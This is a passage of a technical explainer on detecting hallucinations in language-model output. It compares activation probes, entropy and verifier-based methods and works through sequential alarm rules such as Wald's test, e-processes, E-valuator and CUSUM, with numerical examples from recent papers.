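| Method | Long answers, AUC | Long answers, recall | Medical answers, AUC | Trivia, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 30% | 0.64 | 0.81 |
| Token entropy | 0.71 | 30% | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 39% | 0.60 | 0.81 |
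| Linear probe | 0.87 | 65% | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| Probe with adapters | 0.90 | 72% | 0.91 | 0.98 |

The scores on medical prompts are the most impressive, since the probes had never trained on such prompts. The trivia scores are less impressive because Obeso and colleagues kept only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five, and dropping the borderline cases probably raised the scores.

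With a recall of 72% and a false alarm rate of 10%, the probe would flag 72 of the 100 false details in a set of 1,000, along with 90 true ones. Acting on the flags can still improve the score, even though most of them are wrong. If a true claim earns 1 point and a false one loses 4, stating all 1,000 details scores 500, and leaving out the flagged ones scores 698. Hedging the flagged details, at the biography payoffs of 0.5 if true and −1 if false, scores 671. This is lower than leaving them out because a flagged detail has only a 56% chance of being true, and hedging beats omission only when that chance is above two-thirds.

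Performance can fall when probes also have to find the claims. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained one probe on Gemma 3 to mark where each claim begins and ends and another to detect whether the claim is hallucinated, then used probe scores as rewards in training. The second probe had an AUC of 0.94 on validation data, where a stronger model supplied the claim boundaries. The live system used boundaries from the first probe and activations from the retrained model. It caught 56% of hallucinations, and 85% of its flags were correct. These figures are a better guide to how a deployed system would perform than the AUC, though they use one untuned threshold, and a lower one might have caught more.

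It is also unfair to compare a probe trained on about 25,000 labeled answers with entropy, which has had no training. Li, Ma and Wang (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*. They trained a classifier on everything outside the activations, including the text, the token probabilities and the agreement between repeated samples, and then added the activations. This raised the AUC by about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple-choice ones. The open-ended result is weak evidence about biographies, because the task was to recall cybersecurity catalog codes, and for one model the codes alone gave an AUC of 0.98, leaving almost no room to improve. The multiple-choice result is better evidence that much of a probe's information is also available from other sources. Gathering it takes repeated sampling, though, so the probe is still faster.

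### Label errors and transfer

A probe learns the labeler's mistakes along with its correct labels. Claude's labels agreed with a human's on 84% of 50 details, a sample so small that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 92%. If 10% of details are false, a labeler with the recall and false positive rate that Claude had in the test with planted errors would mark 22% as false. A probe that matched those labels perfectly would then estimate, on average, more than twice the real risk. Anyone using the probe needs to recalibrate it on a sample that people have checked carefully before comparing its output with a threshold such as 6/7. AUC doesn't reveal this miscalibration because it depends only on how the probe ranks details.

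Switching the labeler to Claude Opus 4 on 224 test answers changed the AUC by only about 0.01. That is mildly reassuring, but two Claude models using web search are likely to share many errors.

Probes transferred well between models. When Obeso and colleagues ran each of five models, with its own probe, on the others' answers, the AUC was typically within 0.02 to 0.04 of the probe's AUC on its own model's text. Probes on larger models did better, and text from larger models was harder to judge, presumably because it contains some facts that smaller models haven't learned. A probe on Mistral Small did about as well when trained on Llama's answers as on Mistral's own, so a team can reuse the published labels instead of paying for new ones.

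Probes trained only on long text also worked on short answers, coming within 0.05 AUC of trivia-trained probes when tested on trivia. Trivia-trained probes did not transfer well to long answers, where they stayed about 0.10 AUC behind probes trained on long text, however many examples they had. This is unfortunate, because trivia is much easier to label.

### False statements about real things

Probes are weakest when a sentence falsely connects real things. "Elected to the National Academy of Sciences in 1946" contains a real academy and a real year, but may be false of the person in question. Obeso and colleagues told their labeler to count a detail as correct only if it was correct in its sentence, so the training data include some of these errors, but that doesn't establish that a probe can detect them from the activations.

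*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that a model's activations often don't show whether a claim is true, because they mostly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the subject. For example, Barack Obama has strong ties to Chicago in a model's training text. The model may draw on that association to write, correctly, that Obama worked there or, falsely, that he was born there, and its activations mostly reflect the recall in both cases. They look different when the model has learned nothing about a person and invents a birthplace.

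In one study, researchers gave Llama 3 and Mistral 12,293 factual sentences to complete. For each wrong answer, they blocked the model's attention to the subject's name and measured how much the predicted words changed. A large change meant the error came from something the model associated with the subject. On Llama, detectors separated these errors from correct answers with AUCs of only 0.48 to 0.69, compared with 0.86 to 0.93 for the other errors.

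Part of that gap follows from the method, since Cheang and colleagues sorted the errors by the model's internal behavior and then tested detectors that mostly read the internal state. Even so, probes seem most useful for obscure subjects, where most errors are easier-to-detect inventions, such as a made-up birth year for Lindqvist. Among the least-read Wikipedia subjects, association errors made up 1% of Llama's answers and inventions 94%. Among the most-read, the figures were 14% and 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were association errors, which detectors tend to miss.

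### Halting an answer when the score is high

Obeso and colleagues also used a probe to interrupt Llama 3.3 on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. As soon as any token scored above 0.5, they stopped the model and replaced its answer with an admission such as "I don't know". This reduced the share of questions the model attempted from 76.1% to 19.1% and raised its accuracy on the questions it attempted from 27.9% to 50.4%.

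Per 100 questions, wrong answers fell by 83%, from about 55 to 9, while correct answers fell by 55%, from 21 to 10. Across the other four models, wrong answers fell by 80% to 87% and correct ones by 46% to 71%. Obeso and colleagues call the trade-off impractical for users who expect both accuracy and help.

Whether this is a bad trade depends on the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, the score per 100 questions improves from −198 to −28, a large gain, but the result is still worse than never answering. With a penalty of 1, the score rises from −34 to just above zero. The test is also harsher than a long answer would be, because each alarm discarded the entire response. In a biography, the same alarm could remove one date and leave the rest.

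### Doubt about one step and doubt about the whole prefix

*Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) criticizes existing detectors for scoring each token in isolation. This matters most when later text depends on earlier text. Suppose a model works out Lindqvist's age in its private reasoning by writing "She was born in 1912", then "1949 minus 1912 is 37", then "So she was thirty-seven". A detector that judges only the current sentence may report little doubt at the subtraction, which is correct, but the conclusion is still wrong because it relies on the wrong birth year.

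Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, separate the two kinds of doubt. They treat each sentence as a step and write $\mathbf{h}_t$ for the model's internal state after step $t$. The step score is the probability that this step brings in something false or unsupported. The prefix score is the probability that the reasoning so far has come to depend on something false:

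$$c_t^{\text{step}}=P(z_t^{\text{step}}=1\mid \mathbf{h}_t),\qquad c_t^{\text{prefix}}=P(z_t^{\text{prefix}}=1\mid \mathbf{h}_t,\,c_t^{\text{step}})$$

For the step score, Lu and colleagues average the activations within the current sentence only. They give later tokens more weight because those tokens come after the sentence's earlier content. Averaging over the entire prefix would give each new sentence less and less weight. Claude 4.5 labeled more than 10,000 chains of reasoning for both scores. The step probe's AUC was 0.88 for Llama 3.1, 0.87 for Qwen 2.5 and 0.93 for a DeepSeek model.

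Training for the prefix score puts extra weight on being right at the last step, and adds a penalty when the prefix score lags behind the step score:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{sync}}=\sum_t \max\left(0,\;c_t^{\text{step}}-c_t^{\text{prefix}}\right)^2\left(c_t^{\text{step}}\right)^2$$

If a step scores 0.9 while the prefix is at 0.3, the penalty is 0.29. If the step scores 0.4 and the prefix 0.1, the penalty is only 0.014, so weak signs of error have little influence. There is no penalty when the prefix score is higher than the step score, so doubt can persist after a sound step. In the examples that Lu and colleagues show, the prefix score rises quickly after an error and falls only after several correcting steps. This is sensible, because a model that writes "Actually, it was 1921" hasn't corrected its conclusion until it redoes the subtraction.

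The prefix score at the end of the chain predicted whether the final answer was wrong with AUCs of 0.73 for Llama, 0.81 for Qwen and 0.92 for DeepSeek. Accuracy for Llama was 78%, but 73% of the final answers in its data were wrong, so calling every answer wrong would have been 73% accurate. The 88% accuracy for DeepSeek is a much stronger result because only about half of its answers were wrong. Early errors were hard to catch for both models. At a fixed threshold on Llama, the step probes found about a third of the errors in the first third of a chain and over 80% of those in the last third.

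A high step score is a reason to hedge or drop one sentence, while a high prefix score is a reason to abandon a line of reasoning or go back to where it went wrong. The prefix score could mislead in a biography, because a wrong birth year is no reason to doubt that Lindqvist wrote a flora of Gotland.

### Which measure to use

What a system can read usually narrows the choice before accuracy does:

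| Measure | Access needed | Extra work during writing | Earliest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token entropy | Token probabilities | Almost none | Before the model picks the token |
| Linear probe | Activations | One weighted sum per token | Just after the token |
| Probe with adapters | Activations and weights | Slightly more | Just after the token |
| Semantic entropy | Repeated sampling | About ten continuations and their comparison | After the comparison |
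| Probe on a second, open model | The text | Another model reads every token | After the second model reads the token |

With open weights, a linear probe trained on long answers is the best place to start, because it leaves the model's output unchanged and achieves most of the available accuracy. Adapters add about 0.03 to 0.04 AUC but change the model that writes the text. Obeso and colleagues limited this change by penalizing departures from the original model's token probabilities. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the AUC stayed at 0.89 and a judge model preferred the adapted model's answers 53% of the time, so quality barely changed. Step and prefix scores are worth adding when the answer depends on a chain of reasoning.

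Closed interfaces hide the model's activations. If they expose token probabilities, computing entropy takes very little extra work, and its peaks can show where to check more closely. If they return only text, an open model can process that text as it arrives, with a probe applied to the open model's activations. The transfer results support this for models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, but a small model will miss errors that only a more knowledgeable one would detect. Asking the writing model whether a sentence is false is simpler, but Obeso and colleagues found that this achieved AUCs of only 0.58 to 0.68 on long answers.

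A small detector trained on text alone is another option, at least for mathematics. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2026) describes one with 0.6 billion parameters that located errors in solutions better than QwQ-32B, a reasoning model some fifty times its size. On one benchmark, its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 64, compared with 55 for QwQ. But it also wrongly flagged about 5% of the tokens in fully correct solutions, compared with 0.2% for QwQ. A version with 8 billion parameters reduced that to 1.3% at a similar F1. These results may not carry over to biographies, because a detector can check algebra from the text alone but can't check Lindqvist's birth year without already knowing it.

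A system with a tight latency limit can't compute semantic entropy for every claim, even if it runs the ten continuations in parallel. A probe is fast enough, and it is more useful if the system holds back a few tokens before showing them. The median labeled phrase in the Obeso data had five tokens, and nine in ten had no more than 13, so a short buffer can hold a whole name or date until the probe has scored it. Waiting longer improves detection somewhat. In *DRIFT* (2026), a detector that judged whole answers to multi-step questions gained 4.9 points of AUC when it was given the full answer instead of the first 5%. AUC isn't enough to decide how long to wait. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) points out that the usual token-level scores measure accuracy on the average token, while a live system also needs an alarm soon after a false claim begins.

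## Turning a stream of doubt scores into an alarm

A detector that checks every sentence has many chances to flag a good answer by mistake. If each check has a 5% chance of flagging a sound sentence and the checks are independent, an answer of 20 sound sentences has a 64% chance of at least one false flag. Statisticians call this the problem of peeking, or optional stopping. *Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) dates warnings about it to the 1940s and cites a survey in which 56% of more than 2,000 psychologists admitted deciding whether to collect more data after seeing whether their results were significant. According to *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026), ordinary p-values and confidence intervals lose their guarantees under optional stopping. A monitor that reads an answer while the model writes it peeks at every step, so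 it needs an alarm rule that stays reliable however often it checks.

### Wald's sequential test

Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, introduced the sequential probability ratio test, which weighs two hypotheses against each other one observation at a time. Here the hypotheses are that the answer is good and that it is bad. Suppose a detector flags 60% of the sentences in bad answers and 20% of those in good ones. A flag is then three times as likely if the answer is bad (0.6/0.2), and a clean sentence is half as likely (0.4/0.8). The test multiplies these ratios together:

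$$\Lambda_n=\prod_{t=1}^{n}\frac{p_{\text{bad}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(x_t)}$$

where $x_t$ is the detector's result for sentence $t$. It raises the alarm when the product reaches an upper threshold, clears the answer when the product falls to a lower one, and otherwise reads another sentence. For a false alarm rate α and a miss rate β, Wald's approximate thresholds are (1 − β)/α and β/(1 − α). With both rates at 5%, these are 19 and 1/19.

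Three flags in a row bring the product to 27 and raise the alarm. Four clean sentences in a row bring it to 1/16, which is not quite low enough to clear the answer, and a fifth clears it at 1/32. Most answers contain both flagged and clean sentences. After a flag, a clean sentence and two more flags, the product is 13.5, which is too low to raise the alarm without a fourth flag. By Wald's approximation, the test takes about seven sentences on average to reach a decision on a bad answer and about eight on a good one, which is as long as many complete answers.

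The probability that an answer is bad once it triggers the alarm depends on how common bad answers are, as well as on the false alarm rate. If only 10% of answers are bad, the odds that an answer is bad start at 1 to 9. Three flags multiply those odds by 27, which makes them 3 to 1, or a probability of 75%. A payoff table should use this 75%, not the 95% that a 5% false alarm rate might suggest.

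*Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) reviews the theory. Wald's test needs the fewest observations on average of any test with the same error rates, whichever hypothesis is true. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved this in 1948 for independent observations from a fixed distribution. In 1981, Tze Leung Lai extended a weaker version to dependent observations, but it holds only as the error rates approach zero and only if the average evidence per observation settles to a fixed value. The sentences of one answer depend on each other, so the 1948 proof doesn't cover them, and a ten-sentence answer is too short for the average in Lai's result to settle.

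### A threshold that holds however often one looks

Wald's test clears an answer and stops checking it once five clean sentences bring the score down to the lower threshold, so it would miss anything the model invents in the sixth. A monitor can drop the lower threshold and check every sentence to the end. An inequality that Jean Ville proved in 1939 still limits the probability of a false alarm.

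The betting story that Ramdas and colleagues use shows why. A bettor starts with $1 and stakes it on the answer being bad. Each flag triples the money and each clean sentence halves it. In a good answer, 20% of sentences get a flag, so the average multiplier is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1. The game is therefore fair, and the bettor's average wealth stays at $1 however long it lasts.

Now suppose that 6% of good answers took the bettor to $20 at some point. The bettor could walk away at that moment, and those answers alone would contribute 0.06 × 20 = $1.20 to the average. But the average can't exceed $1, and the other answers can't pull it down, because wealth never falls below zero. So at most 5% of good answers can ever reach 20. In general,

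$$P_{\text{good}}\big(\Lambda_n\ge 1/\alpha \text{ for some } n\big)\le\alpha$$

The argument doesn't depend on the number of sentences, so the threshold of 1/α holds for ten sentences or ten thousand. In this example the actual false-alarm rate is below 5%, because the product usually overshoots 20, as when three flags take it to 27. The sentences don't need to be independent either, as long as each bet is fair given everything the bettor has seen so far.

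An e-process is any non-negative running measure of evidence whose average, under the hypothesis being tested, is at most 1 at every stopping time. Ville's threshold limits false alarms on good answers for any e-process, but it doesn't guarantee that bad answers are caught. For example, a bettor who never bets has an e-process that stays at 1 and never catches a bad answer. When the score distributions for good and bad answers are both known, the likelihood ratio is the best choice because its logarithm grows fastest on average if the answer is bad.

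A small refinement catches more of the bad answers that end with the product high but below the threshold. *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) shows that the monitor can multiply the threshold by a random number between 0 and 1 at its final check without exceeding the 5% limit. An answer that ended at 10 would then trigger an alarm half the time. However, a user may find it odd that the same scores sometimes produce a warning and sometimes don't.

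### E-valuator

Someone has to estimate the multipliers. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, do this for systems that solve a problem step by step, while a second model, the verifier, scores the work after each step. The hypothesis under test is that the final answer will be right. For each step, Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier that takes all the scores so far and estimates the probability that the final answer will be wrong. They then remove the base rate:

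$$M_t=\frac{P(\text{wrong}\mid s_1,\dots,s_t)}{P(\text{right}\mid s_1,\dots,s_t)}\cdot\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})}$$

If the classifier gives an 80% chance of failure and 40% of the training runs failed, the evidence for failure is the classifier's odds (4) divided by the training odds (2/3), which is 6. Because the classifier uses the whole history of scores, the method doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

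If the probabilities were exact, $M_t$ would be an e-process and 1/α would be a safe threshold. But estimated probabilities can make $M_t$ grow too fast on solutions that are going well. E-valuator therefore sets the threshold using a separate set of solutions with correct final answers. It records the highest value of $M_t$ in each and places the threshold near the top of those values, with a margin for the limited sample. With the paper's settings, holding false alarms to 5% requires at least 116 correct solutions. With fewer, the threshold is infinite, so the alarm never sounds.

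On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the researchers told each method to keep false alarms at or below 40%:

| Method | False alarms | Wrong answers caught |
|---|---|---|
| Raw verifier score | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated evidence, threshold 1/α with random last look | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

With the threshold of 1/α, the false alarm rate slightly exceeded its limit, probably because of estimation error. E-valuator caught more than twice as many wrong answers as the calibrated verifier score, but it also raised more than twice as many false alarms, so the table doesn't show how they would compare at equal false alarm rates. The 40% limit is also very loose. On MATH, a set of competition problems, stopping doubtful solutions early reduced token use to 84% of the original but lowered accuracy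 from 57% to 49%.

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, tested whether a monitor needs to accumulate evidence. Theirs raises the alarm as soon as the latest verifier score falls below a fixed threshold, which they set on labeled examples. On MATH problems solved by Claude Haiku 4.5 and a small Mistral model, a cautious version of this rule caught about as many wrong solutions as E-valuator but earlier, after about half the steps. The 1/α version of E-valuator exceeded its false alarm limit on the Mistral model when the limit was set at 5% and at 10%.

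This rule is almost the same as the one in the last row of the table, which did badly for Sadhuka and colleagues. The verifiers may explain the difference. On HotpotQA the verifier was Claude Haiku 3.5, which gave a probability as text. Schirmer and colleagues used a model trained to judge mathematical steps, and it read the whole solution so far. If a verifier's latest score already reflects most of the evidence in the prefix, earlier scores add little. The quality of the score had a much larger effect than the choice of rule. When Schirmer and colleagues replaced the verifier with the lowest token probability in each step, the share of wrong solutions caught at a false alarm target of 30% fell from over 90% to around 50%.

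They also showed how to set the threshold to limit missed errors instead of false alarms. That may suit drug doses better, but it causes more interruptions, particularly for a model that is usually right.

In their factual tests, both groups predict whether one final answer will be right, but a biography contains many claims that can each be true or false. If a biography makes nine independent claims, each 90% likely to be true, it has only a 39% chance of being free of errors. An alarm for "this answer contains an error" would therefore be right most of the time, but it wouldn't identify which claim to fix.

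### What sufficiency certificates certify

*Anytime-Valid Answer Sufficiency Certificates for LLM Generation via Sequential Information Lift* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses an e-process to decide when a model has written enough. The method compares the model with a weakened version of itself, such as the same model without the documents it retrieved. For each token, the "information lift" is the logarithm of the full model's probability divided by the weakened model's. If the full model gives the token "1912" a probability of 0.6 and the weakened one gives it 0.1, the lift is ln 6, or about 1.8. Negative values count as zero. The system can stop writing when an e-process built from these lifts reaches its threshold, a rule that limits the chance of stopping too soon.

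The certificate does not show whether 1912 is true, since the lift would be just as large if the retrieved document gave the wrong year. In their experiments, Shihab and colleagues counted a stop as premature if the answer at that point differed from the model's eventual answer or if the text broke off mid-sentence, so a model that is wrong from beginning to end can easily pass this test.

Shihab and colleagues say that they do not certify correctness. In their tests, between 13.2% (formal logic) and 22.7% (legal analysis) of high-lift answers were wrong. Making the system wait for the end of a sentence and a quick check, such as redoing the arithmetic, reduced the share of wrong answers from 18.5% to 10.9% across three benchmarks. Most of that improvement is in correctness, but it comes from the added checks, and the guarantee does not cover it.

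Even the narrower guarantee relies on cautious estimates of how the lift varies. On grade-school mathematics problems with a 10% limit, the rate of premature stops was 12.4% without a safety margin and 8.3% with the default one. The certificates saved between 22% and 28% of tokens in these tests, but they can't serve as an alarm for false claims.

### Answers that turn bad late

A running product includes every earlier score, so it responds slowly when a model starts well and then runs out of facts. Ten clean sentences reduce the product to 1/1,024. Even if every later sentence gets a flag, it takes ten flags to bring the product to 20, because nine bring it only to 19.2.

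CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum", solves this by refusing to let good sentences build up credit. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for industrial quality control. It adds the logarithms of the ratios and resets the total to zero whenever it would become negative:

$$S_t=\max\left(0,\;S_{t-1}+\ln\frac{p_{\text{bad}}(x_t)}{p_{\text{good}}(x_t)}\right)$$

The alarm sounds when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. A flag adds 1.10 and a clean sentence subtracts 0.69. With $h=\ln 20\approx 3.0$, three flags are enough at any point in the answer. Converting the sum back to a multiple makes the difference easy to see:

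| Sentences so far | Running product | CUSUM, as a multiple |
|---|---|---|
| 10 clean | 0.001 | 1 |
| 10 clean, 1 flag | 0.003 | 3 |
| 10 clean, 2 flags | 0.009 | 9 |
| 10 clean, 3 flags | 0.026 | 27 (alarm) |
| 10 clean, 10 flags | 57.7 (alarm) | – |

The alarm is easiest to raise when the detector flags every sentence. If the detector flags 60% of sentences after the change, the running product takes about 26 more sentences on average to raise the alarm, and CUSUM takes about seven.

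Resetting gives up Ville's guarantee. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) describes CUSUM as a repeated one-sided version of Wald's test. Each reset starts a new test with a new chance of a false alarm, so on an endless good text CUSUM is certain to raise one eventually. The useful measure is therefore the average number of sentences before a false alarm, which is about 100 in this example. A ten-sentence answer that stays good has somewhat less than a 10% chance of a false alarm. The running product raises fewer false alarms over hundreds of sentences, but by then it may be too far below the threshold to react to a real change.

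### Treating the start of a hallucination as a change point

Igor Itkin's *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* applies this theory to individual tokens. The onset is the first token that human annotators marked as unsupported. Tokens follow one statistical pattern before the onset and another from it onward, and the detector has to detect the change. The data come from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from supplied source texts. The test set has 2,700 answers, 943 of which contain at least one hallucination.

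Itkin first checked how hallucinated tokens cluster. A faithful token is followed by a hallucinated one 0.44% of the time, or about once in 227 tokens. A hallucinated token is followed by another 90.7% of the time, which gives a mean run of 1/(1 − 0.907), or about 11 tokens. These rates define a first-order Markov chain, in which the next label depends only on the current one. Letting it depend on the previous two, three or four labels improved the fit by less than 0.35% at each step.

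Gary Lorden found in 1971 how quickly any detector can react to a change of this kind. If γ is the mean run to a false alarm, the lowest possible delay is approximately

$$\text{delay}\approx\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}$$

$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here the average log evidence per token after the change. A detector needs about $\ln\gamma$ units of evidence before it can safely raise the alarm, and it receives $D$ units per token. *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) credits George Moustakides with proving in 1986 that CUSUM attains this bound when both distributions are known.

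Itkin describes each token by 33 features, including text statistics, the model's token probabilities and a measure of whether the source supports the text. He estimates that these supply 3.5 units per token, enough to multiply the evidence by about 33. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the bound is (ln 100)/3.5, or 1.3 tokens. A different way of estimating the divergence gives 1.6.

The formula becomes exact only as false alarms become very rare, and 100 tokens is far from that limit. In the flag example, it gives a minimum delay of 12 sentences for a mean run of 100, but CUSUM's actual delay is only about seven. The figure of 1.3 tokens is therefore a rough guide. It suggests that an ideal detector could react within a few tokens if the features really contain this much evidence.

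### Measured delays

Real detectors were much slower. Itkin set each one to a mean run of 100 faithful tokens and measured how long it took to react:

| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, token by token | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Boosted decision trees, token by token | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Recurrent network, simple threshold | 13.4 tokens | 30% |
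| Recurrent network with CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

A recurrent network carries a summary of earlier tokens forward, so it can accumulate evidence without an explicit sum. Adding CUSUM made it the fastest detector, taking 11.5 tokens compared with 30.8 for the linear classifier. But the mean hallucinated phrase is 11 tokens long, so it is often over before the alarm sounds. Unless a buffer holds the text back, such an alarm can only prompt a correction.

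Most onsets never produced a useful alarm. Itkin puts recall near 30%, although the decision trees reached 40%. When a miss counts as all the tokens left in the answer, the average delay rises to between 56 and 66 tokens, and the fastest detector may not be the best. If a miss counts as 80 tokens, the decision trees average a delay of about 55 tokens and the recurrent network with CUSUM about 64.

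Even a recall of 30% is less impressive than it sounds, because Itkin counts an onset as caught if the alarm comes at any time after it, and as missed only if the alarm comes too early or never. In a 120-token answer whose hallucination begins after 40 tokens, an alarm that ignored the text and went off at random with a 1% chance per token would catch the onset 37% of the time, with an average delay of 34 tokens. The comparison is rough, because real false alarms cluster, but it suggests that the delays are better evidence of skill than the recall figures. A delay of 11.5 tokens is clearly better than random, while 30.8 is only slightly better. A drop in early false alarms probably also explains why the recall of the recurrent network with CUSUM rose from 19% to 32% as Itkin made it more cautious by raising the mean run from 50 tokens to 200.

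### Better scores matter more than accumulation

Itkin changed one part of the detector at a time to find out where the improvement from 30.8 to 11.5 tokens came from. Replacing the linear classifier with decision trees, which still judged each token separately, saved 12.9 tokens. Adding CUSUM to the trees saved another 4.5. Replacing the trees with the recurrent network saved 1.9, which is small enough to be chance. So about two-thirds of the gain came from scoring each token better and about a quarter from accumulating scores. When Itkin retrained the detectors with five random seeds, accumulation still saved 3.4 tokens on average. This modest saving fits Snel and Oh's finding that most of the warning comes at the first token of a false phrase, which leaves little to accumulate.

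The same reasoning explains most of the gap from the theoretical bound. The network's score supplied only 0.78 units of evidence per token, compared with 3.5 in the features. At that rate, the formula gives a delay of 5.9 tokens. Calibration can't recover the missing evidence. Halving every score also halves the threshold that produces the same number of false alarms, so the alarm sounds at the same token. A more flexible, nonlinear recalibration raised the evidence per token by only 12%.

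On answers from one Llama model, Itkin also gave the detector a new feature that measured how far five resampled answers contradicted each sentence. By one estimate the feature added evidence, but the delay did not improve. Much of the difference between faithful and hallucinated tokens is in how widely the features vary, and a sum of scores responds mainly to a shift in their average. Itkin suggests that probes of the model's internal activations might supply a clearer shift, but did not test them. They are the natural next candidate because the probes of Obeso and colleagues did well on long answers.

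### How many good answers set off the alarm

One false alarm per 100 tokens may sound rare, but a 120-token answer gives the detector 120 chances. If the false alarms are independent, the share of clean answers with at least one is

$$1-0.99^{120}\approx 0.70$$

In a set like Itkin's, about 1,230 of the 1,757 clean answers would set off an alarm. Catching 30% of the 943 bad answers would add about 280 useful alarms, so more than four in five alarms would be false, even without counting those that come too early in bad answers. The true number of clean answers with alarms is probably lower, because neighboring scores are similar and false alarms cluster in the same answers.

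Keeping false alarms to 5% of clean 120-token answers would require a mean run of about 2,300 tokens between false alarms. The longest that Itkin tested was 200. In theory, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the mean run, so at 0.78 units per token the formula gives 10 tokens instead of 5.9. But the theory assumes that the text stays bad after the change, and most hallucinated phrases would end before the sum reached the higher threshold.

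An alarm that deletes a whole answer should have its limit set per answer. If the alarm only triggers a recheck of one sentence, false alarms do less damage, so a limit per token or per claim makes more sense.

### When scores depend on each other

Ville's inequality holds for dependent sentences only if the multipliers account for the dependence. Suppose a good answer repeatedly mentions an obscure village and the detector flags most sentences that name it. After one flag, the chance that the next sentence is flagged is 50% instead of 20%. A monitor that still triples the product for a flag and halves it for a clean sentence then has an average multiplier of 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.75, so the bet is no longer fair. The answer starts with three flags 5% of the time, compared with 0.8% under independence, and this pattern alone uses up the whole false alarm allowance.

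Itkin's scores were strongly dependent. On clean text, neighboring scores had a correlation of 0.94, and the dependence took about 22 tokens to fade. The formula for independent scores predicted a delay of 5.9 tokens, the standard correction for dependence predicted 126, and the measured delay was 11.5. The correction describes behavior over periods much longer than 22 tokens, but the alarm usually sounded sooner than that. Since neither formula predicts the delay well, a developer has to measure it.

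False alarms are easier to control. E-valuator calibrates on the highest evidence value in each correct solution, so each solution counts as one observation. This controls false alarms even when steps depend on each other, provided that the calibration examples are independent of each other and resemble the answers the system will later write. Sadhuka and colleagues proved their result for any statistic computed from the scores so far, including a CUSUM. A developer could run CUSUM on a few hundred clean answers, record its highest value in each, and set the threshold so that about 5% of those values exceed it, with a small margin for sampling error.

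This still requires enough clean answers, and it fails if the questions change. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, points out that users adapt to earlier replies, retrieval sources change, and companies update their models. A threshold set on last month's biographies may not work for this month's legal questions.

### When the distributions are unknown

A CUSUM requires a model of how scores behave in faithful and in hallucinated text, and using a bad model can be worse than not accumulating scores. Itkin tried a version that assumed each of the 33 features was normally distributed and independent of the others. Its delay was about 41 tokens, longer than the linear classifier's delay without accumulation.

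If a developer knows only a range for each distribution, it is safer to design for the hardest case within it, as *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* does. Suppose the detector flags between 15% and 25% of sentences in good answers and between 50% and 70% in bad ones. The hardest pair to tell apart is 25% and 50%. A flag then multiplies the evidence by 2 and a clean sentence multiplies it by 0.67, so reaching 20 takes five flags in a row instead of three. Detection is slower, but the false alarm limit holds across the whole range, as long as the sentences are independent.

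### What the RAGTruth results leave open

RAGTruth annotators marked text that the supplied source did not support, whether or not it was true. If a document omits Lindqvist's birth year and a model correctly adds it to a summary, the addition counts as a hallucination by this standard. A biography written from memory has no source to compare with, so some of Itkin's features would be unavailable and the delays could be quite different.

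Errors in biographies may also be too brief to look like a lasting change. A wrong birth year occupies a token or two, and the next sentence may be correct. CUSUM then has no run of high doubt scores to add up, so a threshold on the single highest score is the better alarm. Adding up scores is more promising when doubt persists, for example when a model has run out of facts and invents the rest of a person's career, or when later reasoning depends on an early mistake. Itkin measured only the first onset in each answer, so the experiments don't show how to reset the detector after one error and watch for the next.

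A sequential alarm has more evidence when it monitors many answers instead of one. Xie proposes scoring each completed interaction and watching the scores for a change, such as a rise in hallucinations after a model update. Because the series can include thousands of answers, the alarm can require strong evidence and still go off in time to protect most later readers. It would signal that the developer should recalibrate the detector or send answers for human review, but it would come too late to correct the answers that triggered it.

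## Deciding when to end the answer

An alarm means that part of an answer is probably false, but the system still has to choose between repairing one sentence and ending the answer. Ending it is right only if the rest of what the model would write is worth less, on average, than writing nothing more, and the system has to estimate that value before the model writes the text.

### Working backwards through three steps

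Suppose a model solves a problem in three steps and then gives a final answer. A right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. Giving up earns 0.4, perhaps because a person then takes over. After each step the working is either sound or doubtful, and it is sound after the first step 70% of the time. Sound working stays sound at the next step 80% of the time, while doubtful working becomes sound 25% of the time. After the third step, sound working leads to a right answer 90% of the time and doubtful working 10% of the time.

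Backward induction solves this problem from the end. After step 3 the model should answer if the working is sound, for an expected 0.9, and give up if it is doubtful, for 0.4. Now go back to step 2 and suppose the working is doubtful. Finishing regardless would succeed only 30% of the time, which makes giving up look better. But the model can also take the third step and then decide, which is worth 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.525. Repeating the calculation for earlier steps gives the last column of this table:

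| Position | Always finish | Give up once the chance of success is below 0.4 | Decide after step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
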